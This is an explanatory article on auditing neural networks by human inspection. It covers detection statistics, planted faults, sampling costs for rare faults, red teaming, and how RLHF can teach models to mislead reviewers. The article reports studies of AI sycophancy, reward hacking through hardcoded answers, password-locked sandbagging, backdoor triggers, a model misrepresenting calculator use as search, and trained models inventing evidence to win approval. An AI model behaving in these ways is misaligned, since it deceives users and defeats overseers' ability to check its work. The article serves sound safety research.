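# Human inspection of neural networks: what it finds, what it costs and where it fails

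## What is it to audit a neural network by human inspection?

In human inspection of a neural network, a person examines the network's outputs or internal workings and judges whether something is wrong. It is one way to audit an AI system. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) quotes a definition of an audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that apply to a system. Developers audit their own models, and outside auditors also audit them before or after release. Krywko reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves.

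A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. An input, such as a photograph or a question, enters the network as a list of numbers. The network combines this list with its weights in a series of layers. The intermediate results are its internal activity, which varies with the input. The last layer produces the output, such as a label for the photograph or the next piece of text. During training, a procedure compares outputs with the desired answers, or scores them, and repeatedly makes small changes to the weights so that better outputs become more likely. No programmer writes the resulting rules, so nobody can read the code to find out why a given input produces a given output.

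How much of a neural network an auditor can examine depends on their access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets them examine the weights and, through them, the network's internal activity.

### Why a test set is not enough

Developers usually evaluate a network on a test set, a collection of inputs with known answers that were not used in training. Casper, Li and colleagues, in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, point out two weaknesses of this method. A test set cannot reveal failures on kinds of input it does not contain, and if it shares a bias with the training data, a network scores better for having learned that bias. Their experiment illustrates the first weakness. They trained an image classifier to make 12 bizarre mistakes, one of which was to label any picture with a certain smiley emoji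 pasted into it as a bullfrog. The network's accuracy on ordinary test images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, and an auditor could not tell from that figure that emojis caused mistakes.

The same thing happened in a commercial product in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The update did well in the company's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the good results and began to withdraw it within days. The testers had noticed a problem that the evaluations missed, but they had not identified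 it as sycophancy, and their reports were too vague to give the company much to act on.

### What people inspect

The OpenAI testers were reading single outputs, which is the simplest kind of inspection. A person sends the model a prompt, reads the answer and judges it. This needs no special tools, but it finds a problem only if somebody reads an answer that shows it. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist who leads the AI research nonprofit Transluce, told Krywko that sampling random interactions for people to evaluate "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

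When an AI system works as an agent, taking many actions in a row to finish a task, its final output may reveal very little about how it got there, so inspectors read the transcript, the full record of the run. For *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark built from the runs of agents that operate a computer, three annotators labelled each run independently. Each read every screenshot, action and piece of written reasoning before judging whether the agent had done its task.

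A person can also inspect an explanation of why a network gave a particular answer. The most common explanation for images is a saliency map, which marks the parts of the input that most affected the output. For a photograph with the smiley emoji in one corner, a good map would mark only the emoji, giving the inspector reason to suspect it.

Finally, people inspect units inside the network. A unit is a single neuron, or a single learned direction in the network's activity. For an image network, a computer can generate a picture that strongly activates a chosen neuron, and a person then tries to say what the picture resembles. Researchers call this feature visualisation. For language models, people more often read words. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined a model that other researchers had trained to favour cats. It compared the model's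 internal activity with that of the original model on unrelated web text, and translated the average difference into words. The top results included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

### Kinds of fault

A fault here is a behaviour, or a cause of behaviour, that a network's developers or users would not want. Four kinds recur in the research.

A spurious correlation is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. If most pictures of horses in the training data carry a photographer's watermark, a network can learn to detect the watermark instead of the horse. Such shortcuts can do more harm in medicine. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained language models to take demographic shortcuts in answering clinical questions, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman. To check that the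 models had learned the shortcut, they compared cases that differed only in whether the demographic detail appeared.

A trojan, or backdoor, is a fault that someone deliberately puts into a network so that a particular trigger in the input produces a chosen wrong output. The emoji is one such trigger. Casper and colleagues also relabelled a small share of training images that happened to contain a fork, so that the network learned to classify images with forks as cicadas.

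Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. For example, a programming agent that must pass a set of tests may write the expected answers into its program instead of solving the problem. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) lists hardcoding answers as one of five such strategies, along with exploiting leaked instructions and selecting a favourable grader.

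Sandbagging is when a model performs below its real ability on a test. Developers and governments use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide how many safeguards a model needs, so a dangerous model that sandbags on these tests can appear harmless and be given too few safeguards.

### The inspector as a detector

An inspector's job, like that of a smoke alarm or a medical test, is to report a fault when it is present and stay silent when it is not, whatever the material or the fault. Two numbers describe how well the inspector does this. Sensitivity is the share of real faults that the inspector reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of faultless items that the inspector reports as faulty. Medical authors usually give specificity instead, one minus the false-alarm rate.

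The value of a report also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all items that contain the fault. Suppose an inspector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 20% reads 1,000 outputs, of which 50 contain a fault.

| | Fault present | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector reports a fault | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| Inspector reports nothing | 5 | 760 | 765 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

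The inspector finds 45 of the 50 faults, but only 45 of the 235 reports, or 19%, are correct. If half of the outputs had faults, 82% of the same inspector's reports would be correct. These percentages come from a medical example in *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care*, a guide to evidence for diagnostic tests, but the arithmetic is the same for people who read AI outputs. An experiment in which half of the items contain a fault can therefore make reports look far more trustworthy than they would be in ordinary use, where the fault may be rare. Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate carry over better from experiments to ordinary use. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes, though it notes that they can also shift somewhat with the population and study design.

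### Agreement between inspectors

To fill in the table, somebody has to know which items really contain a fault. Often nobody does, and researchers fall back on a weaker check: they give the same items to two people and count how often the two agree. Raw agreement is misleading, because two people who guessed at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

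A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of a baby's heart rate. One finds 6 abnormal and the other 9, including the same 6. They agree on 17 of the 20, so observed agreement is 0.85. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each kept their own rate of "abnormal" verdicts but assigned them at random. Both would say "abnormal" with probability 0.30 × 0.45 and both "normal" with probability 0.70 × 0.55, so chance agreement is 0.52. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69.

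Correcting for chance agreement matters most when faults are rare. Suppose two inspectors read the same 100 transcripts and each reports faults in five, with no overlap. They agree on 90 transcripts, but only because both passed them. The agreement expected by chance is 0.905, so kappa is slightly below zero, which is appropriate because the inspectors did not agree on any faults.

Published figures for agreement between people inspecting AI transcripts vary. In *Hippo* (2026), two people agreed on 195 of 200 agent runs, with a kappa of 0.95. In *LocalLSTC* (2026), two people labelled 185 runs for several kinds of failure. They agreed 87.6% of the time on whether a run contained any failure (kappa 0.751), but kappa for single labels ranged from 0.792 for runs stuck in a loop down to 0.472 for the catch-all "other". Inspectors may find it easier to agree that something went wrong than on what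 it was.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) measures reward hacking by leaving optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Two AI models judged the runs. On the task that needed the most nuanced judgment, they agreed 86.4% of the time, almost the same as in *LocalLSTC*, but kappa was only 0.52. The two kappas imply chance agreement of about 72% in *BAITBENCH* and 50% in *LocalLSTC*, so similar raw agreement can reflect quite different amounts of agreement beyond chance.

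Even a high kappa does not show that the inspectors are right, since two people who miss the same fault will agree perfectly about it. *BAITBENCH* shows that AI judges can also agree and be wrong. In 23 runs where its two judges agreed, the human label contradicted them in five. The researchers had picked mostly difficult cases for people to label, so this proportion is not an estimate of how often such judges err.

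### Planted faults as a yardstick

To measure sensitivity, researchers need faults that they know are present. Natural faults that inspectors miss mostly remain unknown, so nobody can count them. Researchers therefore usually plant a fault and ask others to find it without telling them what it is. A language model with a planted fault is often called a "model organism", by analogy with the laboratory mouse.

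An advantage of planting a fault is that researchers can check that it works before anyone looks for it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, built models that underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and required each model's score to rise by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test when the password was present. This showed that the model had an ability it was not using without the password. They also mixed in harmless models with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, so that they could observe false alarms as well as misses. Planting also lets researchers repeat a test on many faults. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, released 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it seldom reveals when asked.

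Planted faults are also not always clearly distinct from natural ones. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that, without strong assumptions, nothing distinguishes a planted trigger from a feature already in the data. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a tennis ball works as a trigger although no one put it there for that purpose.

The main doubt is whether planted faults are as hard to find as natural ones, and they are probably often easier. Planting tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response, so Casper and colleagues warn that finding trojans "may be a much easier challenge than real-world debugging". The cat model also suggests this. It was trained so narrowly that traces of cats appeared in its activity even on unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed such traces in the models where the researchers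 tried it.

Planting a fault in a model can also affect its ordinary outputs. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined a set of the smaller AuditBench models, whose training documents describe a fictional AI called PRISM-4 from a fictional company, Nexus. Of 18,584 completions, 15.2% mentioned one or the other, often with no connection to the prompt. These mentions would help an inspector, but a model that had picked up the same behaviour by accident would not produce them. A developer of AuditBench replied that the benchmark's core results came from a different, larger set of models. Another commenter thought "fried" was too strong, but accepted that the planted behaviours were too conspicuous for a hard test of auditing.

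Other evidence suggests that planting a fault can make it harder to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing, and a reader of the transcripts had no such reasoning to catch. They say that a model that came to sandbag by itself might reveal its strategy, or might resist discovery more actively. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 models with planted quirks, using a tool that translates internal activity into words. The tool showed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their original general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A clumsily planted fault may therefore be hard to read because the training damaged the rest of the model.

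In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of how much the method of planting a quirk affects how easily it is found. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small language models by seven training methods, and tuned the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Success at finding the quirk from internal activity still differed widely between methods. The quirk was often harder to find when they worked it into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural fault would arise, than when they added it in the usual separate round of training afterwards. The experiment used AI systems and automatic scores instead of human inspectors, so the size of the effect for humans is unknown.

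The detection rate for planted faults depends partly on how the faults were planted, so it is not a measure of how often inspectors find natural faults. Comparisons between inspectors or between tools are more reliable because both can be tested on the same models, but the result can still depend on which models are used. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which helped an AI auditor on their easier models often made it do worse on the harder ones. A comparison is more convincing if it holds across several ways of planting the fault.

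## How many outputs must people read to find a rare fault, and at what cost?

How many outputs someone must read to be likely to find a fault depends on how common the fault is and how reliably the reader notices it. Veterinary epidemiologists have the same problem when they decide how many animals in a shipment or a country to test for an infection. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* collects their formulas, all of which allow for a test that misses some infected animals. The same reasoning applies to a person who reads AI outputs and overlooks some of the faulty ones.

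### The chance of at least one find

Suppose an auditor draws outputs at random from a model's ordinary use. Let p be the base rate of the fault and s the inspector's sensitivity. Each output contains the fault with probability p, and the inspector notices a fault that is there with probability s, so reading one output leads to a find with probability ps. It leads to no find with probability 1 − ps. If the outputs are independent of each other, the inspector gets through n of them without a find with probability (1 − ps)^n. The chance of at least one find is therefore

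1 − (1 − ps)^n

*Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection*, a paper on disease surveys, uses a more general formula that includes false alarms. If the false-alarm rate is f, an item is reported with probability ps + (1 − p)f. The simpler formula omits the second term because a false alarm doesn't count as finding a fault.

For a 95% chance of a find, (1 − ps)^n has to equal 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ps). The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − ps) is very close to −ps when ps is small, so

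n ≈ 3 / (ps)

Reading 10,000 outputs is not enough to be confident of finding a fault that occurs once in 10,000 outputs on average. A perfect inspector would find it 63% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 70% about half the time. For a fault with rate p and an inspector with sensitivity s, a 50% chance of finding the fault requires reading about 0.7/(ps) outputs, and a 99% chance requires about 4.6/(ps).

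The formula fails if the outputs are not independent. When faults cluster in a few long conversations, an auditor who samples many replies from each one learns less than from the same number of independent replies.

### What a clean sample shows

Inspectors often read the whole sample and report no faults. Medical researchers use the same approximation in reverse here and call it the rule of three: if none of n patients in a trial had a particular side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3/n. If an inspector reads n outputs and has a sensitivity of s, the limit is 3/(ns). For example, if an inspector with a sensitivity of 70% reads 3,000 outputs and reports no faults, they can rule out a base rate above 1 in 700 with 95% confidence. A service that sends ten million messages a day could still be sending about 14,000 faulty ones each day.

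The limit is the highest rate at which a sample would still contain no faults 5% of the time. It does not estimate the true rate, which may be far lower or zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule can make some unobserved side effects seem more frequent than they are.

A clean sample also cannot prove that a fault is absent. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* points out that certainty would require a perfect test on every member of the population. An auditor cannot test every output of a language model, because most of them have not been generated yet.

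*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The first question is harder to answer for AI outputs because it depends on s, the chance that an inspector recognizes a fault, which may be close to zero. A model that sandbags on a test gives wrong answers that can look like honest mistakes. If the inspector cannot tell the two apart, finding no sandbagging in a sample of any size does not rule it out.

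The limit also applies only to the kind of input the auditor sampled. A trojan whose trigger never occurs in the sample has a base rate of zero there, even if it causes faults on other inputs.

### What the reading costs

If a fault occurs in 1 of every 10,000 outputs and an inspector notices it 70% of the time, the formula gives about 42,800 outputs for a 95% chance of finding it. At two minutes each, reading them takes about 1,430 hours, or roughly eight months of full-time work for one person, and costs about $57,000 at $40 an hour.

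On average the sample contains just over four faulty outputs, and the inspector finds three. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the inspector also raises about 2,140 false alarms, so only one report in about 700 is correct. Someone must then check every report, which adds about 360 hours and $14,000 if each check takes ten minutes.

If the fault occurs once in a million outputs, the reading, the cost and the false alarms all grow a hundredfold. The auditor must read 4.28 million outputs, which takes 142,700 hours and costs $5.7 million. The auditor can expect to find the fault three times and raise 214,000 false alarms.

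Measured base rates span much of this range. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports how often GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, misbehaved in ChatGPT conversations. AI graders checked its replies for 20 kinds of behaviour. Per 100,000 replies, they flagged fabricated facts in 322, "calculator hacking" in 35 and prohibited content about self-harm in 3.7. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The graders make mistakes, so these rates are approximate. The table applies the example's assumptions to them.

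| Base rate | Outputs to read | Hours | Cost | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 322 in 100,000 (fabricated facts) | 1,330 | 44 | $1,800 | 66 |
| 35 in 100,000 (calculator hacking) | 12,200 | 405 | $16,200 | 610 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 42,800 | 1,430 | $57,000 | 2,140 |
| 3.7 in 100,000 (self-harm content) | 115,700 | 3,860 | $154,000 | 5,780 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4,280,000 | 142,700 | $5.7 million | 214,000 |

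A small team can afford the first two rows, but almost no one who relies on human readers can afford the last. The two-minute figure is for short replies. If the outputs are agent transcripts that take half an hour each, the $57,000 in the middle row becomes $856,000. The cost of labelling the units inside a network likewise grows in proportion to the number of units.

Williams and colleagues had AI systems read the outputs, but their study shows how much a very large sample can reveal. They took recent conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write another. This splits the coverage problem into the two parts of the formula: the sample must be large enough, and the audit must be sensitive enough to notice the faults in it.

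Williams and colleagues calculated that with a sample of about 700,000 replies, they could expect to detect new kinds of misbehaviour down to a rate of 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000. The rule of three would give 1 in 233,000 for the same sample. Their threshold is higher because they assumed that the audit would reveal a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least ten times, and because they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. Requiring ten occurrences is a sensible precaution, since someone who does not know what to look for may not see a pattern in one odd reply.

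They had little evidence that the audit would catch every behaviour that occurred ten times. In retrospect, it would have caught calculator hacking before release, but that is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. At two minutes a reply, people would have needed 23,300 hours to read the same sample.

Even this method misses still rarer failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives about 1 in 200,000 messages as the lowest rate it can measure. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

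Auditors can read fewer outputs by choosing where to look. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. Doubling the base rate halves the number of outputs to read, from 42,800 to 21,400 in the example. But finding no faults in these conversations is weak evidence about the rest, and the method works poorly for faults that users do not notice.

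Anthropic has instead tried to forecast rare behaviour by extrapolating from much smaller evaluations. The forecasts rely on its finding that the risk of the most dangerous queries follows a power law as the number of queries grows. This method needs fewer samples, but the auditor must already know which behaviour to measure.

### People miss more when faults are rare

The calculation so far uses a fixed sensitivity, but people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

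Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the low-prevalence effect in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Other researchers have since found the effect in searches for letters, skin lesions and road hazards. It also affects professionals, including radiologists and airport screeners, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports.

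This matters for anyone who plans an audit from an experiment in which half of the items were faulty. If sensitivity in the experiment was 93%, the auditor would plan to read 32,200 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that occurs once in 10,000 outputs. If sensitivity drops to 70% in real use, that chance falls to 90%, which is tolerable.

A large drop in the detection rate greatly increases the number of outputs an inspector must read. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of 40% or more among untrained people looking for rare targets, and up to 95% among baggage screeners at work. An inspector who missed 95% of faults would have to read about 600,000 outputs.

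One cause is that people who have answered "nothing there" many times in a row can get into the habit of giving that answer before they have finished looking, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains. Another is that they come to demand stronger evidence before they report anything. According to *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search*, the current theory is that people then detect only the most visible or typical targets. This would be a serious problem in an audit, where the most valuable find is often a fault that nobody has seen before. But a more reluctant inspector should also raise fewer false alarms, so the example's figure of 2,140 false alarms may be too high.

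The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe's group later tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that helped was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people were told whether they were right. It also increased false alarms, which suggests that it made people more willing to report a target, not better at seeing one. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when monetary rewards for different targets were unequal, although prevalence still influenced them more than reward did.

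Older research on vigilance, the ability to stay attentive over long periods, also suggests that people are more likely to miss items when they are rare. In those experiments the signal was brief, so a moment's inattention was enough to miss it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with mammography, where the image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. AI outputs also stay available, so a reader whose attention lapses can reread them, but may not bother after hundreds of harmless answers.

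All of this evidence comes from other inspection tasks, mostly searches for a known kind of object in a picture. An auditor reads sentences, spends longer on each item and may not know what the fault looks like, so the strength of the effect for AI outputs is uncertain. The base rates still give reason for concern. Radiologists who screen for breast cancer in North America see three or four cancers per 1,000 women, about as common as fabricated facts in GPT-5.4's replies, and the other faults in the table are much rarer.

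### Provoking faults instead of waiting for them

People can also try to make a model fail. This is called red teaming, a term from security, where one team plays the attacker to test another's defences. Red teaming makes faults more common in the outputs people read, sometimes by a factor of thousands, so they need to read far fewer to find one. But the share of attempts that succeed does not show how often ordinary users will meet the fault, and an unsuccessful search may only mean that the team did not think of the right attack.

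*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) is the first large public record of such work. It covers 38,961 attempts by 324 crowdworkers in the United States to make Anthropic's models of the time say something harmful. Most of the workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. They could finish at least ten conversations an hour. A smaller group earned $20 an hour. After each conversation the workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and by these ratings they succeeded about 35% of the time.

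At the Mechanical Turk rate, a conversation cost between $1.50 and $1.90. A self-rated success took about 17 minutes of work and cost about $4.30 to $5.40. Pay for the whole collection would have been roughly $58,000 to $74,000, slightly more than the $57,000 in the sampling example, but the collection yielded over 13,000 successes instead of three finds.

The comparison makes red teaming look better than it should, because the workers were looking for any harmful statement and the models had weaker safeguards than today's. Nearly half of the attempts targeted one model whose only safeguard was a set of example conversations in its prompt. Ganguli and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback, one of their safety methods, became harder to red team as they got larger, so the cost of a success was already rising in 2022.

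The search was also less varied than the number of attempts suggests. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attempts. Some workers filled in the same template repeatedly, which made sense because they were paid by the task. Nobody tried to get harmful code out of the models, although their training data included code. In their own informal testing, the researchers also found successful types of attack that were missing from the collection.

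People also disagreed on what counted as a success. Three reviewers rated each of 1,000 conversations, and the researchers compared their ratings with the original worker's. Agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two judges, was only 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to success or failure. Without the original worker, it rose to at most 0.55. The 35% yield therefore depends heavily on who rates the conversations.

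### Human and automated red teaming

Ganguli and colleagues called fully manual red teaming expensive and possibly slow, and planned to compare it with automated methods. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) published a large comparison in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on a public platform with 30 security challenges, each of which required the user to get past a language model's protections. The platform verified every solution automatically, so the study avoided the disagreement between raters that affected Ganguli and colleagues' work.

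Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 28% on the easiest challenge to 0.03% on the hardest. Users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried, but 41% of users never solved any. The number of attempts per user again varied widely, with a median of 18 and a maximum of 37,698.

Users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of their challenges, against 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. The rate was 76.9% for those who automated everything and 63.1% for those who mixed the two methods. Much of this advantage probably comes from the number of attempts, which averaged 472 in an automated session and eight in a manual one. Automation may well have had a lower success rate per attempt. Users also chose their own method, and those who can write a program for the task may be more skilled to begin with. Automation was inferred from the pattern of attempts, with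 the help of AI judges, and some manual work was probably counted as automated.

Manual users who succeeded took a median of 1.5 minutes to reach a solution, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated approaches. Mulla and colleagues report that manual users were 5.2 times faster, but these medians imply a ratio of nearly eight, so the exact ratio is doubtful. They also warn of a selection effect, because people don't write a program for a challenge they can solve by hand in two minutes. The figures therefore do not show that a person would beat a program on the same hard problem.

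*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why such comparisons are difficult in general. People who enter open competitions range from experts to beginners, and beginners may submit most of the attempts, so an average understates how well a skilled team would do. Attempts also differ in cost. An automated method may make orders of magnitude more attempts and still be the better choice if it finds more faults or takes less time. For an auditor with a budget, dollars and hours per distinct fault would be more useful than success per attempt, but Mulla and colleagues do not report what an automated solution cost.

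The literature nonetheless tends to favour combining manual and automated red teaming. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes manual red teaming as slow and demanding of skilled staff. It says automation saves a lot of time and money, but is best used to support human experts. Mulla and colleagues suggest that people find promising lines of attack and programs try out the variations.

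Developers also combine red teaming with sampling, because each covers a gap in the other. OpenAI's account of its simulated deployments recommends using them to estimate how often fairly common misbehaviour will occur, and using red teaming for failures too rare to show up in a sample. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists both simulated deployment and adversarial auditing, along with fixed tests and monitoring.

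However many attempts people make, they still have to decide what counts as a fault. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) observes that red teaming has no standard definition of success, and argues that automation should therefore complement human judgment, not replace it. But some of the crowdworkers in 2022 asked the models for dangerous technical information, and Ganguli and colleagues could not be sure that those workers knew enough chemistry or weapons engineering to tell whether the answers were harmful.

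## Can people catch mistakes in work they could not do themselves?

The crowdworkers' difficulty in judging chemistry answers can arise whenever a model does work that its inspector could not do. Inspection can still succeed, because checking is often easier than doing. Suppose a puzzle asks for true-or-false values for 100 variables that meet a long list of conditions. Finding such values can require an enormous search, but a person can check a proposed solution by going down the list and reject it if any condition is unmet. Developers rely on this difference when they train language models on human ratings, because people who could not write a good answer may still recognise one.

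The advantage has limits. A reviewer can reject work after finding one error but must check all of it before approving it, so approval takes more effort as the work gets longer. A reviewer with too little time has to skip parts, and one without the right expertise can read a false step without noticing the error. The hardest errors to catch are those adapted to get past the reviewer, which can arise when developers train a model to win approval.

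### Critiques that point out flaws

OpenAI researchers Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested whether a model could help people find flaws in summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). They gave labellers a text of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, a question about it and a short summary that answered the question. The labellers wrote down every flaw they could find. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques from a model. The summaries came from the same model, from people who did the task honestly, or from people who deliberately included a hard-to-notice flaw. The author of each misleading summary later checked whether the labellers had found the planted flaw.

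Labellers who worked alone found the flaw in a misleading summary 27% of the time, and those with critiques found it 45% of the time. Both figures have a margin of error of about five percentage points, which suggests a sample of very roughly 100 misleading summaries. The researchers set no time limit and asked labellers to take long enough to cover every possible critique at least 90% of the time. They also told labellers to read only as much of the text as they needed, which may have led some to stop too early.

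Reviewers who see more suggestions may also accept more bad ones. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 73% of critiques valid when labellers worked without help and 71% when they had it, so the share of invalid critiques barely rose. But labellers wrote more critiques when they had help. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

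Labellers found something to criticise in 54% of the model's own summaries when working alone and in 78% with help. They found flaws less often in the work of larger models, perhaps only because those models made fewer errors. Models could also sometimes identify a poor answer without producing a critique that explained what was wrong with it, and Saunders and colleagues saw no clear sign that this gap closed as models got larger.

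### How training on approval hides errors

Saunders and colleagues also warned that a model might learn to give answers that look good to a careless evaluator but are systematically flawed. Nobody has to intend this. It can follow from the ordinary steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. People compare or rate a model's answers.
2. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgments, because asking people about every answer would cost too much.
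3. Further training makes answers with a high predicted rating more likely.
4. An error that reviewers notice lowers the rating, so it becomes rarer. An error they overlook costs nothing and stays. Anything that makes errors harder to notice, such as a confident tone or an invented statistic, raises the rating and becomes more common.

Suppose that 100 of a model's answers are wrong, 80 in ways that reviewers usually notice and 20 in ways they usually miss. If reviewers catch 90% of the noticeable errors and 10% of the others, they catch 74 of the 100, a sensitivity of 74%. Now suppose that training removes three-quarters of the noticeable errors and none of the others. The model now gives only 40 wrong answers, but reviewers catch just 20 of them, a sensitivity of 50%. An auditor must then read 3.7 times as many outputs to find one error.

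Hidden errors can also become more frequent in absolute terms. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this happens for agreement with a user's false belief. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours high rewards. In the simplest case, all answers that agree with the user earn the same reward, and all answers that correct the user earn d less. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(βd). If βd = 2, a model that agreed 10% of the time before training would agree 45% of the time afterwards.

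The reward gap d comes from the raters. If they prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model will score those answers higher. Training amplifies this preference but does not create it, and the effect is close to zero in a model that almost never agreed with false beliefs before training. Such gaps were common in Shapira and colleagues' experiments, and they shifted behaviour in every configuration tried.

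### People approved more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the prediction on people. They used two small language models of about seven billion weights each. One answered questions about passages of around 3,700 words, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs.

The reading task used two reward models. One was trained on people's ratings of answers and arguments in that task, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. The programming task rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in a collection. This imitated the habits of reviewers in a pilot, who wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

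The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. These evaluators judged the model's answers to 250 questions in each task, from both before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they could run the programs on their own test cases.

| Task and reward | Wrong judgments, before | Wrong judgments, after | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
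|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific ratings | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the share of wrong answers that readers caught fell from 59% to 35%, and their overall accuracy was worse than chance. The share that programmers caught fell from 70% to 52%.

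Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540), so laziness does not explain the change. Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, rather than for a gullible few. The best evidence for the mechanism comes from a comparison model that Wen and colleagues rewarded for correctness instead of approval. It got more answers right, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

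After training on human approval, the reading model argued for wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so reviewers relied more on their own three to five tests. Its faulty programs could pass all of these tests, while faulty programs from the model before this training typically failed the first one.

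These errors also differed from planted ones. A method that reads a model's internal activity had detected bad code from a model with a planted backdoor almost perfectly, but a similar method did little better than chance on the models in this experiment. This is another reason to doubt that methods that work on planted faults will also work on natural ones.

The programming result is somewhat artificial because the reward copied a known weakness of the reviewers. The reading result based on general preferences is harder to dismiss, because those preferences came from Chatbot Arena, which was a widely used source of feedback.

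### Code reviewers and a critic model

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) studied reviewers who had much more time. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and other contractors reviewed it. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. They could run the code and consult manuals.

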